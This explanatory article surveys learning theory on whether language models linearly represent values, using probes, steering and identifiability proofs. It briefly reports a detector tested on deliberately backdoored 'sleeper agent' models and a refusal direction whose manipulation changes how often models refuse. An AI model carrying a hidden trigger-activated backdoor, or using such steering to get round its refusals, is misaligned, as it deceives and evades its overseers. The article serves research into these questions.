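# What self-supervised learning theory says about which values a pretrained model represents

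## What it means for a language model to represent a value

Self-supervised learning is training on a task whose answers come from the data itself. Developers first train large language models, the systems behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, this way. They give a neural network an enormous collection of text, and the network learns to predict each word from the words before it. Nobody labels the text for honesty, fairness or good taste at this stage. Researchers can still often recover something about human values from the vectors (lists of numbers) that a language model computes while it reads, using only a weighted sum of the numbers in a vector.

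In a typical experiment, a model reads two replies to the same request, and the researcher tests whether a weighted sum of the model's internal numbers can identify the reply a person preferred. It can, though sometimes only slightly more often than the 50% expected from guessing. *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States* (Kirin, 2026) reports 61.5% accuracy on a small model that had already had some training beyond text prediction. The version without that training scored 55.5%, but under an earlier protocol that gave results several points too low.

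Mathematical results on what self-supervised training must produce inside a network explain why some information can be read out of a model trained to predict text. Whether they also explain readouts of values depends on which values, and on what we mean by saying that a model represents them.

### How prediction produces vectors

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. From the text so far, the context x, it computes a vector f(x), the context's embedding. It also stores a vector g(y) for each possible next token y, that token's unembedding. The probability of each next token then follows from one formula:

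p(y|x) ∝ exp(f(x)·g(y))

The dot means the sum of the products of the two vectors' matching coordinates. The sign ∝ means dividing by the total over all tokens, so that the probabilities sum to one. *All or None* (Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues, 2024) shows that decoder-only transformers, the design behind most current language models, fit this form.

Real embeddings have thousands of coordinates, but two are enough to show the mechanism. Suppose the context "The clerk found a wallet and" has embedding (1, 0.5), the context "The thief found a wallet and" has embedding (0.5, 1), and only three tokens can follow.

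| Next token | g(y) | Clerk: f(x)·g(y) | Clerk: probability | Thief: f(x)·g(y) | Thief: probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| returned | (2, 0) | 2 | 67% | 1 | 19% |
| kept | (0, 2) | 1 | 24% | 2 | 51% |
| sold | (−1, 2) | 0 | 9% | 1.5 | 31% |

Training adjusts f and g to lower a penalty, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. If the clerk's sentence continues with "returned", the penalty is −ln 0.67, or about 0.4. If it continues with "sold", the penalty is about 2.4. The penalty has no term for whether returning wallets is good, so a model lowers it only by matching how often clerks in the training text return them.

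A transformer processes text through a stack of layers. At each token position it keeps a running vector, called the residual stream, and each layer adds to it. The vector after layer ℓ is the vector after layer ℓ−1 plus a contribution from attention, which brings in information from other positions in the text, and a contribution from a small network that transforms the vector at a single position (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026, *Understanding AI from the Inside*). The embedding f(x) is the running vector at the final position after the last layer and a rescaling step.

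Researchers can read the residual stream at any layer, but only the final vector enters a plain dot product with g(y). A vector from a middle layer passes through further nonlinear steps before it affects a prediction. Nelson, Fumero and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Identifiability in Representation Learning*, point out that the established theorems for GPT-type models cover only the final vectors, whereas experiments on values often read the middle ones. A theorem and an experiment can therefore both be correct while describing different vectors in the same model.

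### Reading and changing the vectors

A linear probe is a linear classifier or regression that researchers train on a model's internal vectors to predict a label. Its score is w·h + b, where h is the internal vector, w is a list of weights and b is a constant. A property is linearly accessible if a weighted sum of the vector's entries plus a constant can recover it. In the wallet example, the weights (2, −2) with b = 0 give the clerk a score of +1 and the thief a score of −1. This probe works because its weights equal g(returned) − g(kept), so its score is the logarithm of the probability of "returned" divided by the probability of "kept".

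Steering means adding a chosen vector to a model's internal state to see how its output changes. A common method, which Barez and colleagues call difference-in-means, finds this vector by subtracting the average vector for examples of one behaviour from the average for examples of another. With one example of each, the thief's embedding minus the clerk's is (−0.5, 0.5). Adding this to the clerk's embedding lowers the probability of "returned" from 67% to 19%. Steering tests whether changing the internal state changes the output, whereas a probe can only find a pattern that correlates with a label.

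The stage of training at which a model is measured also matters. A base model has had only pretraining, the initial training on text prediction. Post-training is the later training on instructions, human ratings or rewards that turns a base model into an assistant. Not all papers use these terms this way. *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* (Sinha, Garg and colleagues, 2026) probes for human preferences before and after six kinds of preference training, but its "base" models are public checkpoints that developers had already tuned to follow instructions. A preference signal in those models therefore does not show what pretraining alone produced.

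### Knowing, inferring and valuing

"The model represents honesty" can mean at least three things.

Representing a value can mean encoding information about it. A language model represents honesty in this sense if its internal states differ systematically between honest and dishonest acts. This is factual information, like the information that whales are mammals, and encoding it does not by itself make the model honest.

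Representing a value can mean inferring what somebody else values. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, give an example from a story written by a base model. Linda wants her former colleague David to recommend her for a job, but David secretly wants the same job and writes her a lukewarm reference. Marks et al. argue that the model must represent what each character believes and wants to write this plot, and that it must do the same for the participants in a web-forum argument to continue it.

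Representing a value can also mean having a valuation, an internal state that tracks how favourable an option is and affects which option the model chooses. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes evaluations from descriptions with the example of an ice cream, which a system may represent as good (an evaluation) or as cold (a description). To count as an evaluation, a state must predict what the model prefers across tasks and contexts, it must shift when the model's preference for the same task shifts, and changing it must change the model's choices. The paper reports a "preference vector" in one post-trained model that meets all three conditions.

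*BACH-V* (2026) instead distinguishes three levels, which are interpreting an abstract value, grounding it in concrete cases and acting on it. The first two are both knowledge in the sense used here. The scheme omits inference, which matters for models that learn from text because text is full of people who value different things.

The three meanings call for different evidence, and an experiment's labels are the quickest way to tell which one it addresses. An experiment tests knowledge if its labels sort acts into honest and dishonest, and inference if they describe what a given character wants. To test for a valuation, the labels have to come from the model's own choices, and those labels are harder to get. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that probing works for belief-like states but does not obviously extend to goals, because it would first require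 independent information about what the goals are. Human ratings of replies do not provide that information, because a probe that predicts them shows that the model's vectors carry some information about the raters' preferences, which could be true even if the model had no preferences.

### A novelist, a letter and a refusal

A represented value can strongly influence what someone writes without being that person's own. For example, a novelist writing a convincing villain knows that poisoning a rival is cruel, and she works out page by page what a man like this would want. His greed has a large effect on her sentences but none on how she treats her own rivals, and no reader concludes that she would poison anyone. The values of her own that guide the writing are about the book, so she picks the crueller scene because it is the better scene.

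Marks and colleagues compare a pretrained model to an author in this way. They use "persona" for any character the model learns to simulate in text, including the default assistant that users talk to.

Suppose a base model is given the first half of a racist letter. The second half is most likely racist too, so training favours a network whose vectors carry the writer's contempt forward. The network clearly infers that contempt, and it also represents a good deal about which words insult whom. Valuation is harder to rule out here than it was for the novelist, who has a life outside the book, because a base model only continues text. The contempt might therefore count as the model's only valuation while it continues the letter. But the contempt goes away easily, which counts against this reading. If the letter is replaced with an answer from the person it insults, the same weights predict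 indignation.

If the contempt belongs to anyone, it belongs to the persona. Philosophers disagree about whether personas exist and have mental states, but none of the following positions attributes the contempt to the network itself. *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations* (2026) defends realism about characters, the view that simulated characters exist and have beliefs, desires and intentions. It opposes the "illusionist" view that no such characters exist. Marks and colleagues take the practical view that it is sensible to discuss the values of David and Linda, though attributing values to the network may be fraught.

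*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) rejects the separation of knowledge from values altogether. It argues that a language model selects each step of a response as plausible in context, guided by the many implicit values it absorbed from human writing, and so gives ethical answers by default. The wallet table gives the premise some support, because a single probability there combines facts about clerks with norms about wallets, and the formula doesn't separate them. But it doesn't follow that the model's answers are ethical by default. The model absorbs the implicit values of everyone whose writing it learns from, and the context determines which of those values govern the next word. After the letter's racist opening, for example, the plausible continuation is more racism.

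In the last case, an assistant refuses to help write a threatening message. A refusal may not be a valuation, but there is causal evidence about refusals. Barez and colleagues describe an experiment in which Arditi and colleagues (2024) averaged the residual-stream vectors over prompts that a model refuses and subtracted the average over matched prompts that it answers. Intervening along the resulting direction strongly changes how often models refuse, though the details vary between models.

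So the direction influences refusal, but a state can cause behavior without ranking outcomes, as the internal state of a smoke alarm does when it makes the alarm sound. The refusal direction would count as a valuation if activation along it also rose and fell with how the model ranks ordinary options, such as a poem against a spreadsheet, and changed when those rankings changed. The refusal experiment alone does not show whether this happens. It also does not show whether refusal involves inference, since an assistant may refuse because some state tracks what the user intends to do with the message, or only because the request contains certain words.

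### Present, accessible, matching and used

The word "represents" covers several properties. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) sorts the ways in which neuroscientists, philosophers and computer scientists use it. The paper separates whether an internal state carries information, whether the information is useful for the system's goals, whether its format is usable, and whether the system actually uses it. For human values, the second property should instead be whether the information matches the concept people have in mind, because a language model's goals are part of what is in dispute.

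An internal state carries information about a property when it depends statistically on that property. This is a very weak standard. A person's heart rate carries information about excitement, and by the same standard the first layer of a language model "represents" nearly everything about its input text.

Linear accessibility is a stricter condition than the presence of information. Baker and colleagues give the example of the retina, whose signals contain the identity of the object in view, but in a form that no simple readout can extract until the brain has processed them further. Restricting the probe to weighted sums also guards against the probe computing the answer itself, since a flexible enough classifier can combine fragments of information into an answer. One check, which Barez and colleagues credit to Hewitt and Liang (2019), is to train the same probe on random labels. If a probe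 reached 90% accuracy on honesty and 85% on random labels, only the five-point difference would be evidence that the vectors represent honesty.

A high score does not establish that a readout matches a human concept. Barez and colleagues report that MacDiarmid and colleagues (2024) tested a detector on "sleeper agents", models that researchers had deliberately trained to misbehave when a trigger appears in the prompt. They built the detector using only the difference between answering yes and answering no to "Are you doing something dangerous?" It separated triggered from untriggered prompts with a score above 99%, where 50% is chance. This does not show that the detector reads the model's concept of danger, because the experimenters' explanation was that the two groups of vectors lay so far apart that many directions would have separated them.

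The same mistake is possible in the wallet example. The direction (2, −2) measures whether "returned" is more likely than "kept" as the next word. Someone could call it an honesty direction because it scores the clerk above the thief, but a clerk who returns wallets only while the manager is watching would score just as high.

The remaining property is use. Baker and colleagues imagine a rat looking for food in a maze, where the texture of the walls is easy to decode from its brain but irrelevant to its route. To test whether a model uses the information a probe decodes, researchers can delete the probe's direction from the vector and see whether the output changes, a method called amnesic probing. Deleting the (2, −2) direction from the two wallet embeddings turns both into (0.75, 0.75). "Returned" and "kept" then become equally likely for both the clerk and the thief, so the original predictions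 did depend on that direction. In a real network, an unchanged output would be harder to interpret, because the model may never have used the information or may hold a second copy elsewhere. Steering can also mislead, because an added vector can disturb several features at once and produce the expected behaviour in an unintended way.

Some philosophers include use in the definition of representation. Harding (2023) proposed that a pattern of activations represents something only if the system uses the information to perform a task. *Representation in large language models* (2025) objects that this ties every attribution to a particular task and makes the definition less general. For values, it seems better to leave the definition open and report separately whether the information is present, whether it matches the human concept, and whether the model uses it, because a model often meets some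 of these conditions without the others. Even evidence of use doesn't show that the model holds the value. A novelist writing a greedy villain represents greed as people ordinarily understand it and uses it to decide what the villain does, without valuing greed.

### Agreement and correctness

Nelson and colleagues distinguish two further terms for what the mathematics can guarantee about a representation. Statistical identifiability means that every best-trained model of a given kind ends with the same representation, up to a simple transformation such as a rotation. It concerns agreement between training runs, and one can check it without knowing how the text was produced.

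Structural identifiability means that a model's representation matches the latent variables that generated the data, up to a simple transformation. Latent variables are unobserved factors, such as a writer's aim. Proving structural identifiability requires an assumption about how the data was generated, because agreement between models cannot establish this.

Two language models trained on the same text can learn the same direction, up to rotation and rescaling, and people may label that direction "honesty". This agreement doesn't show that the label is right, because both models may be tracking something that only correlates with honesty in the training text, such as the conduct that writers tend to praise.

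## Which distinctions next-word prediction makes linearly readable

Identifiability concerns a model's whole representation. Other theorems start from a single labelling task that a person cares about and give conditions under which any model that predicts the next word well must support a linear readout for that task.

### Classification as sentence completion

*A Mathematical Exploration of Why Language Models Help Solve Downstream Tasks* (Saunshi, Malladi and Arora, 2020) begins with the example of classifying film reviews. A favourable review is more likely to continue with ":)" than with ":(", so anyone who knew the true next-word probabilities could classify a review by subtracting the probability of ":(" from the probability of ":)". This is a weighted sum, with weight 1 on ":)", −1 on ":(" and 0 on every other word. But the two emoticons have very little of the probability, because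 most reviews continue with a word like "The" that starts another sentence. Appending "This movie is" to each review moves much more of the probability onto words such as "good" and "boring". The sum can then also give "amazing" a larger weight than "good", because it is stronger praise.

Saunshi and colleagues call a task natural if a weighted sum of the true next-word probabilities solves it. The score of a context x is Σ v(y)p\*(y|x), where p\*(y|x) is the true probability of word y after x and v(y) is the weight on y. The sign of the score is the predicted label. A task is (τ, B)-natural if some set of weights, none larger than B in absolute value, achieves an average loss of at most τ.

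The definition allows the hinge loss, among others. The hinge loss on a text is zero if the text's score is at least 1 on the correct side of zero, and otherwise it is the amount by which the score falls short of that. A classifier that scores every text 0 has a hinge loss of 1, so an upper bound greater than 1 on the loss is useless.

τ mostly reflects how ambiguous the task is. By an informal argument in the paper, it is at most four times the Bayes error, which is the error rate of the best possible classifier. B reflects how rare the telling words are. If the words that give away the label have a total probability of 1%, they can contribute at most 0.01 × B to the score, so a score of 1 takes weights of 100. In general B is about one divided by the probability of the telling words.

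### What a softmax model has to match

A real model computes its predictions with a softmax, p(y|x) ∝ exp(f(x)·g(y)), where f(x) has far fewer coordinates than there are tokens in the vocabulary. In the small version of GPT-2, which Saunshi and colleagues used, f(x) has 768 coordinates and the vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens. Such a model usually cannot match the true probabilities p\* exactly, even with unlimited training.

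One derivative shows what it does match. For a single context, the expected penalty is

−Σ p\*(y|x) f(x)·g(y) + log Σ exp(f(x)·g(y))

and its gradient with respect to f(x) is

Σ p(y|x)g(y) − Σ p\*(y|x)g(y).

At the minimum of the loss, the gradient is zero, so the average unembedding under the model's predictions equals the average under the true probabilities. If each word y has weight v(y) = λ·g(y), where g(y) is its unembedding and λ is a fixed vector, the average weight is therefore also the same under both. These weightings form the subspace spanned by the unembeddings. Outside that subspace, the model's probabilities can be wrong even when its loss is as low as it can go.

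Suppose that in the wallet example "kept" and "sold" had the same unembedding, (0, 2). The model would then have to give the two words equal probabilities in every context. If the true probabilities were 40% and 10%, its best prediction would be 25% each. The total would still be correct, so the model could still predict how often the clerk returns a wallet. But encoding in f(x) whether a dishonest clerk keeps wallets or sells them would not reduce the training loss.

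Saunshi and colleagues argue, again informally, that this matters mainly for fine distinctions. If the word vectors reflect which words are interchangeable, a linear classifier should still be able to separate "good" from "bad", but it may not be able to separate "good" from "nice".

### When the error bound is informative

Let ε be the amount by which a model's average loss exceeds the lowest possible loss, measured with natural logarithms as in the wallet example. For a (τ, B)-natural task, Saunshi and colleagues prove that the best linear readout of the model's predicted probabilities has

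loss ≤ τ + √(2B²ε/γ).

Here γ measures how common the task's texts are in the training corpus. It is the largest number such that every text's probability in the corpus is at least γ times its probability in the task. If the task uses film reviews and they make up a thousandth of the corpus, γ is 0.001.

The proof has three steps. First, errors in the predicted probabilities can change a context's score by at most B times the sum of the errors' absolute values. Second, Pinsker's inequality bounds that sum by √(2 × the excess loss on that context). Third, the average excess loss on the task's texts can be as high as ε/γ, because a model could make all its errors on those texts.

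Suppose the excess loss is 0.01 per word. The table gives the size of the square-root term, which comes on top of τ.

| Probability of the telling words | B | Added loss if γ = 1 | Added loss if γ = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 | 14 | 447 |
| 10% | 10 | 1.4 | 45 |
| 50% | 2 | 0.28 | 8.9 |

Only one of the six entries is below 1. When the telling words carry 1% of the probability, the bound is informative only if ε is below 0.00005, or below 0.00000005 with γ = 0.001. The column for γ = 0.001 is probably too pessimistic, since it assumes that the model fails precisely on the texts of interest. Saunshi and colleagues also prove a version that replaces γ with a measure of how the model's errors are actually distributed. That measure is close to 1 if the errors look random and do not depend on the context.

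The table also shows why a prompt can help. If "This movie is" raises the probability of the telling words from 1% to 50%, B falls from 100 to 2 and the added loss shrinks fifty-fold. The prompt also makes γ smaller, because γ now refers to reviews followed by "This movie is", which are rarer than reviews. The bound depends on B²/γ, so the prompt improves it in this example unless prompted texts are more than 2,500 times rarer than unprompted ones.

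A sharper theorem with the same formula holds for softmax models. It measures ε against the best model with the same unembeddings, so having too few coordinates does not loosen the bound, but it requires the task to be solvable with weights of the form λ·g(y). The theorem covers a readout of the average unembedding, Σ p(y|x)g(y), whereas linear probes usually read an internal vector such as f(x). The two vectors would be linearly related if log Σ exp(f(x)·g(y)) were a quadratic function of f(x). In GPT-2 the linear relation holds only roughly. The best linear fit left 18% to 39% of the average unembedding's squared length unexplained, depending on the texts.

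Saunshi and colleagues tested the sentence-completion idea by training linear classifiers on GPT-2's outputs for a standard set of film-review sentences. The probabilities of the two emoticons alone gave 78.7% accuracy, and those of about 30 hand-picked tokens gave 82.6%. The average unembedding gave 83.3%, or 87.3% with the prompt. The emoticons work quite well even without a prompt, although they must be rare continuations. The bound for them is presumably vacuous, in which case this proof does not explain why they work.

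The embedding f(x) did better than any of these, at 87.5% without the prompt and 89.4% with it. The paper acknowledges that its theory does not explain this advantage. This is a limitation because f(x) is closer to what researchers probe in practice.

They also trained a small GPT-2 model from scratch and compared its prediction loss with its sentiment loss at successive points in training. A square-root curve fitted the results, but this is fairly weak support for the theorem because they chose three constants in the curve to fit the data, including the unknown lowest possible loss.

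### Recovering a speaker's type from the next word

The definition of a natural task assumes that suitable weights exist. Wei, Xie and Ma (2022), in *Why Do Pretrained Language Models Help in Downstream Tasks?*, instead derive them from an assumption about how text arises. In their model, a hidden state such as the speaker's type generates each word, and the task depends on the posterior, the probability of each state given the text. They analyse models that fill in a missing word from the words around it, and they assume that these models output exactly the right probabilities. The central step applies to next-word prediction too. If the text so far is informative about the next word only through the state, then

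p(next word | text) = Σ p(next word | state) p(state | text).

The predicted probabilities are therefore a linear function of the posterior, and the question is whether one can invert that function.

Suppose a colleague is either candid or a flatterer, and comments on each talk using one of three words. At first we think the two are equally likely. The colleague then calls a talk "weak". A candid speaker is four times as likely as a flatterer to say this, so the posterior becomes 0.8 for candid and 0.2 for flatterer. To predict the next comment, we average the two speakers' word probabilities using these weights.

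| Speaker | "weak" | "superb" | "fine" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candid | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.70 |
| Flatterer | 0.05 | 0.35 | 0.60 |
| 80% candid, 20% flatterer | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.68 |

We can run this backwards. The probability of "weak" is 0.05 plus 0.15 times the probability that the colleague is candid, so

p(candid) = (p(weak) − 0.05) / 0.15 = (0.17 − 0.05) / 0.15 = 0.8.

The same weights and constant work for every posterior over these two types, so a model that learned only to predict comments would support a linear readout of the colleague's candour.

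However, the inversion amplifies errors. If the model's probability for "weak" is off by 0.01, the inferred probability of candour is off by about 0.07. If that word were the only clue and the two speakers used it at rates only 0.01 apart, the same error could move the inferred probability from 0 to 1.

In general, the inversion works if the states' word distributions are linearly independent, meaning that no state's distribution is a weighted sum of the others'. Wei and colleagues prove that, under this condition and a regularity condition on how states change, a linear readout of the model's predicted probabilities solves any task that a linear classifier on the posterior can solve. As with natural tasks, the readout's input is the probabilities, so extending the result to a readout of f(x) takes a further argument. Other theorems instead recover the logarithms of posteriors from f(x).

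The colleague might also be a tactful speaker, who uses the three words with probabilities (0.125, 0.225, 0.65), exactly the average of the candid speaker's and the flatterer's distributions. A prediction with these probabilities could mean that the colleague is certainly tactful, or that the colleague is equally likely to be candid or a flatterer. No function of the three probabilities, linear or not, can tell these cases apart. The formula above gives 0.5 in both. It now measures an average degree of candour, with a tactful speaker counted as half candid, rather than the probability that the colleague is candid.

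The difference does matter for later words. If the next comment is "weak", someone who was unsure whether the colleague was candid or a flatterer should now expect another "weak" with probability 0.17, while someone who knows that the colleague is tactful should stay at 0.125. A good predictor must therefore distinguish the two cases eventually. But it can do so by looking back at the earlier text when the difference starts to matter, so the final vector at the present position need not encode the difference. *Predictive Latents for Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) states the general rule that a compressed representation may drop any feature of the past that does not change the next-token distribution.

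### More states than words

Linear independence is impossible if there are more states than words. Wei and colleagues expect real language to exceed this limit. If a state combines just 20 yes-or-no traits, covering topic, grammar, mood, aim and so on, there are more than a million states. Linear independence can also fail within the limit, as it does in the tactful speaker example, which has three states and three words.

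Prompt tuning relaxes the condition. It keeps the model's weights fixed and trains an extra input vector, placed before the text, that need not correspond to any real word. In the analysis, this vector acts like evidence that rules out states irrelevant to the task, so only the word distributions of the remaining states need to be linearly independent. Those states must include every state the task depends on, and the analysis also requires a technical condition on which states can follow which.

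Suppose the posterior is 0.5 candid, 0.2 flatterer and 0.3 tactful, and we want to know whether the colleague is at least twice as likely to be candid as to be a flatterer. The answer is yes, since the ratio is 2.5. But a posterior of 0.65 candid and 0.35 flatterer gives the same predicted word probabilities, and there the answer is no. No readout of those probabilities can therefore be right in both cases. If the prompt is one that no tactful speaker could have produced, the tactful type is ruled out and the first posterior becomes about 0.71 candid and 0.29 flatterer. The ratio is still 2.5, and a linear readout now gives the right answer.

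The theorem shows that such a prompt exists if the model processes the artificial vector as an ideal reasoner would, but not that a linear readout would already have worked on the unprompted vectors. Researchers also need labels to find the prompt, so success with a tuned prompt is weaker evidence about pretraining than success with a linear probe alone.

Wei and colleagues also study text with a persistent memory, in which some hidden facts, such as the subject or sentiment of a passage, stay fixed while the grammar changes from word to word. This setup probably suits values better, since a speaker's aim usually outlasts a sentence. Here the word distributions have to be linearly independent only at informative positions. The readout can ignore a word like "the", which carries little information about sentiment. But the readout finds the informative positions by using attention over the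 whole text, so this result does not show that the hidden facts can be read linearly from a single vector.

The experiments testing these ideas used models trained on artificial text, generated by a process with a vocabulary of 10 words and between 4 and 30 hidden states. Prompt tuning beat a linear readout of the predicted probabilities at every size, and it helped most when there were more hidden states than words. In a separate test on text generated with a memory, the attention readout reached nearly 100% accuracy. These results support the mechanism, but the text came from the same kind of process that the theorems assume.

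The same inversion appears outside next-word prediction. *Predicting What You Already Know Helps* (Lee, Lei and colleagues, 2020) analyzes predicting one part of the data from another when the two are independent given the label. The best prediction is then the average of the predicted part under each label, weighted by that label's posterior probability. If these per-label averages are linearly independent, a linear map recovers the posterior from the prediction. Lee and colleagues say that exact conditional independence rarely holds in practice, so they extend the result to approximate independence, with an error that grows as the two parts become more dependent given the label.

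Tosh, Krishnamurthy and Hsu (2020), in *Contrastive estimation reveals topic posterior information to linear models*, train a model to judge whether two half-documents come from the same document. They assume the halves are independent given the document's mix of topics. If each topic has an anchor word (a word that occurs in no other topic), linear functions of the resulting representation can recover the expected value of any polynomial of the topic proportions.

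Predicting half a document also avoids the limit on states, because there are far more possible half-documents than words. In the example above, two comments can separate cases that one comment cannot. The chance of hearing "weak" twice is 1.6% from a tactful speaker and 2.1% from someone equally likely to be candid or a flatterer. A next-word model is trained to predict one word at a time, so these guarantees do not directly apply to its final vector.

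### What later work changed

In *Connecting Pre-trained Language Models and Downstream Tasks via Properties of Representations*, Wu, Lee and Ge (2023) study readouts of the logits, the products f(x)·g(y) that a softmax turns into probabilities. These readouts are closer to ordinary probing because the logits are linear in f(x). They show that a low prediction loss does not guarantee a good readout, for two reasons.

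A model can have nearly optimal loss while a linear classifier on its logits fails, for two reasons. First, the loss barely depends on very rare words. If the classifier relies on a word with a probability of 1 in 100,000, setting that word's logit too low by 5 raises the loss by at most 0.0001 but can flip the classifier's output. Second, adding the same number to every logit leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so a model could shift all its logits by a different amount on each text without changing the loss. This would ruin a readout that compares logits with fixed thresholds, though not one that uses only the difference between two logits.

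Wu and colleagues restore a guarantee by assuming that the task ignores very low logits and that an "anchor vector" exists. The anchor vector is a fixed vector whose dot product with f(x) approximates the logarithm of Σ exp(f(x)·g(y)), summed over all but the most likely words. Subtracting that product from each logit cancels the arbitrary shift. The approximation was good in most of the GPT-2 and OPT models they tested and weaker in two.

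The paper's error bound is proportional to ε instead of √ε, which is better when ε is small, but the constant is large. If each text is as common in the task as in the corpus, words irrelevant to the task carry at least half the probability, and the margin separating the two classes is 1 on the paper's normalised scale, the bound on the error rate is 1,152ε. This is informative only if ε is below about 0.0009.

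Zhao, Chen and Du (2023) prove in *Blessing of Class Diversity in Pre-training* that pretraining on diverse prediction targets can greatly reduce the number of labelled examples needed for a later task, such as training a probe. They measure diversity by the smallest singular value of the last layer, which is large only if the layer's word vectors vary substantially in every direction.

*Learning Representations through Token Prediction* (Wang, 2026) brings several of these results into one framework. Accurate prediction makes the distance between two words' vectors reflect how much their contexts differ, with an error term of √(prediction error / frequency of the rarer word). For a prediction error of 0.0001, this term is 0.1 if the rarer word makes up 1% of the text and 10 if it occurs once in a million words. The distance between contexts is at most 1 on Wang's scale, so the bound is uninformative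 in the second case, and much moral vocabulary is closer to that case than to the first.

Wang also splits a linear probe's excess error into a part inherited from pretraining and a part due to having few labels. More labels reduce only the second part. The first part is small only if the evidence for each class is approximately linear in the representation. For values, the framework therefore comes close to assuming the linear readability we want to explain.

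### Approval, politeness, fairness and a concealed aim

Approval is the easiest case, because it has nearly the same structure as film sentiment. After a description of an act and the words "What she did was", much of the probability falls on words such as "right", "wrong", "brave" and "cruel". B is therefore small, and τ is also small in clear cases. The readout gives the approval the writer is likely to express next, so it is an inference about the writer.

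Whether politeness is linearly readable depends on the position in the text. Suppose polite writers open a request with "could", "would" or "please" 60% of the time, and blunt writers do so 20% of the time. At the start of a request, the probability that the writer is polite is then (p − 0.2)/0.4, where p is the total probability of those three words. An error in p is multiplied by only 2.5 in this estimate. After "Could you send me the", however, the next word is probably "report" or "file" for both types of writer. Their next-word distributions are nearly the same there, so the theorems no longer guarantee that politeness can be read from the final vector. Averaging a probe's accuracy over all positions mixes these two cases.

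Prompts do not resolve disagreement about what is fair. "The manager split the bonus equally, although Ana did most of the work. This was" can continue with "fair" or "unfair", depending on whether the writer thinks rewards should follow effort. The true next-word probabilities average over the writers who might have produced the text. If the labels come from randomly chosen raters and 20% of them dissent on every case, the Bayes error is 20%. The paper's limit on τ is then 0.8, close to the worthless value of 1. Text that identifies the writer's outlook would reduce the ambiguity, but the theorems would then support a readout of what that kind of writer would call fair, which may differ from what a particular rater means by the word.

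A concealed aim is the hardest case. If David writes Linda a lukewarm reference and perfectly hides that he wants the job himself, his letter has the same word probabilities as one from a sincere but unimpressed colleague. No amount of training on such letters can teach a model to separate the two types of writer. The letter gives no evidence about which type wrote it, so the posterior over types equals the prior.

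In the story, the narrator has told the reader what David wants, so the posterior is informative. But when David writes "Linda was always on", the next word is "time" whether he is scheming or sincere. Under the rule in *Predictive Latents for Autoregressive Language Models*, a model can leave his aim out of the final vector at that point, although a real transformer may keep it there or in earlier layers. If the text continues with "What David really wanted was", the next words depend directly on his aim, so identifying it becomes a natural task.

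## Whether models that predict alike also represent alike

A model's predictions constrain what information its final vector must contain, and they may also determine how the vector stores that information. If so, a probe that detects cruelty in one model should work on every model that makes the same predictions, once the probe's weights are adjusted. Otherwise, the probe's success may be specific to one training run.

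### Identical predictions

Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, proved that if two softmax models have the same number of coordinates and give every next token the same probability after every context, then their embeddings f and f′ are related by an invertible matrix A, with f(x) = A f′(x) for every context x. The matrix A does not depend on x. This property is called linear identifiability.

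The theorem requires the embeddings, and the differences between unembeddings, to vary in every direction of the representation space (the diversity condition). In the version that later papers use, only one of the two models has to satisfy this condition.

The proof is short. It starts from the equation behind the wallet probe:

ln [p(returned|x) / p(kept|x)] = (g(returned) − g(kept))·f(x).

The two models agree on the left side, so they also agree on the right. This fixes one weighted sum of the coordinates of f(x), with weights (2, −2). Comparing "sold" with "kept" fixes another, with weights (−1, 0). The two sums determine both coordinates. With d coordinates, the argument needs d such comparisons, and therefore at least d + 1 tokens. Together, the equations are Lᵀf(x) = L′ᵀf′(x), where the columns of L and L′ are the differences between unembeddings. Multiplying both sides by the inverse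 of Lᵀ gives f(x) = A f′(x).

Models that make the same predictions can still have different embeddings. If we replace every embedding (a, b) in the wallet model with (a + b, b) and every unembedding (c, d) with (c, d − c), all the dot products stay the same, and so do the predictions. The clerk's embedding becomes (1.5, 0.5) and the thief's becomes (1.5, 1). The old probe weights (2, −2) no longer work, but the weights (2, −4) again give the clerk +1 and the thief −1.

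The angle between the clerk's and the thief's embeddings does change, with their cosine similarity rising from 0.80 to 0.96. So the predictions determine which linear readouts exist, but not the cosine similarity between two vectors. If the honesty and kindness directions are almost perpendicular in one model, they may not be in another model with the same predictions.

The diversity condition is easy to satisfy in practice, since language models have far more tokens than coordinates. Roeder and colleagues also trained two small word-prediction models with two-dimensional vectors on the same corpus. The two sets of embeddings looked different, but a fitted linear map made them nearly match. They report that this kind of agreement improves with more data, larger networks and longer training.

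### Coordinates that do not affect predictions

Marconato and colleagues removed both the diversity condition and the requirement that the models have the same number of coordinates. Without diversity, a model can have coordinates that don't affect its predictions. Suppose we add a third coordinate to the wallet model and set it to 0 in every unembedding. The embeddings can then have any number there, such as a perfect cruelty score in one model and noise in another, without changing any prediction.

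Their theorem first discards the parts of the vectors that cannot affect any prediction. Two models make identical predictions if and only if an invertible linear map relates what is left. The number of dimensions left, called the model's "effective complexity", depends only on the predictions, so it is the same for two models that make identical predictions. The theorem therefore applies even if one model has 768 coordinates and the other has 1,024, as long as they use the same tokens.

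Two models would satisfy the premise of identical predictions if both matched the true probabilities of text exactly. Marconato et al. point out that this may be impossible for any model of this form. A softmax gives every token a positive probability, but some sequences presumably never occur in real text.

### Asking whether an act is cruel

Marconato and colleagues also define a version of probing in which the model's own answers replace human labels. Take a text s that describes an act, and append the question "Is this act cruel?" The model then gives some probability to "yes" and some to "no". The definition asks whether we could have read these probabilities from the embedding of s alone, before the question. With two possible answers, this means that there are weights w and a constant b such that, for every text s,

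ln [p(yes | s, question) / p(no | s, question)] = w·f(s) + b.

The paper calls this relational linear probing. The softmax form would guarantee the equation if the embedding were taken after the question, but it doesn't guarantee it for f(s), which is taken before the question. The equation does hold for f(s) if, for example, appending the question always multiplies the embedding by the same matrix and adds the same vector.

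Suppose f(s) has two coordinates, where the first is 1 if the act causes pain and the second is 1 if the person is trying to help. Let w = (6, −6) and b = −3.

| Act | f(s) | w·f(s) + b | Probability of "yes" rather than "no" |
|---|---|---|---|
| A boy skims a stone across a pond | (0, 0) | −3 | 5% |
| A boy pulls a cat's tail | (1, 0) | 3 | 95% |
| A vet stitches a cat's wound | (1, 1) | −3 | 5% |
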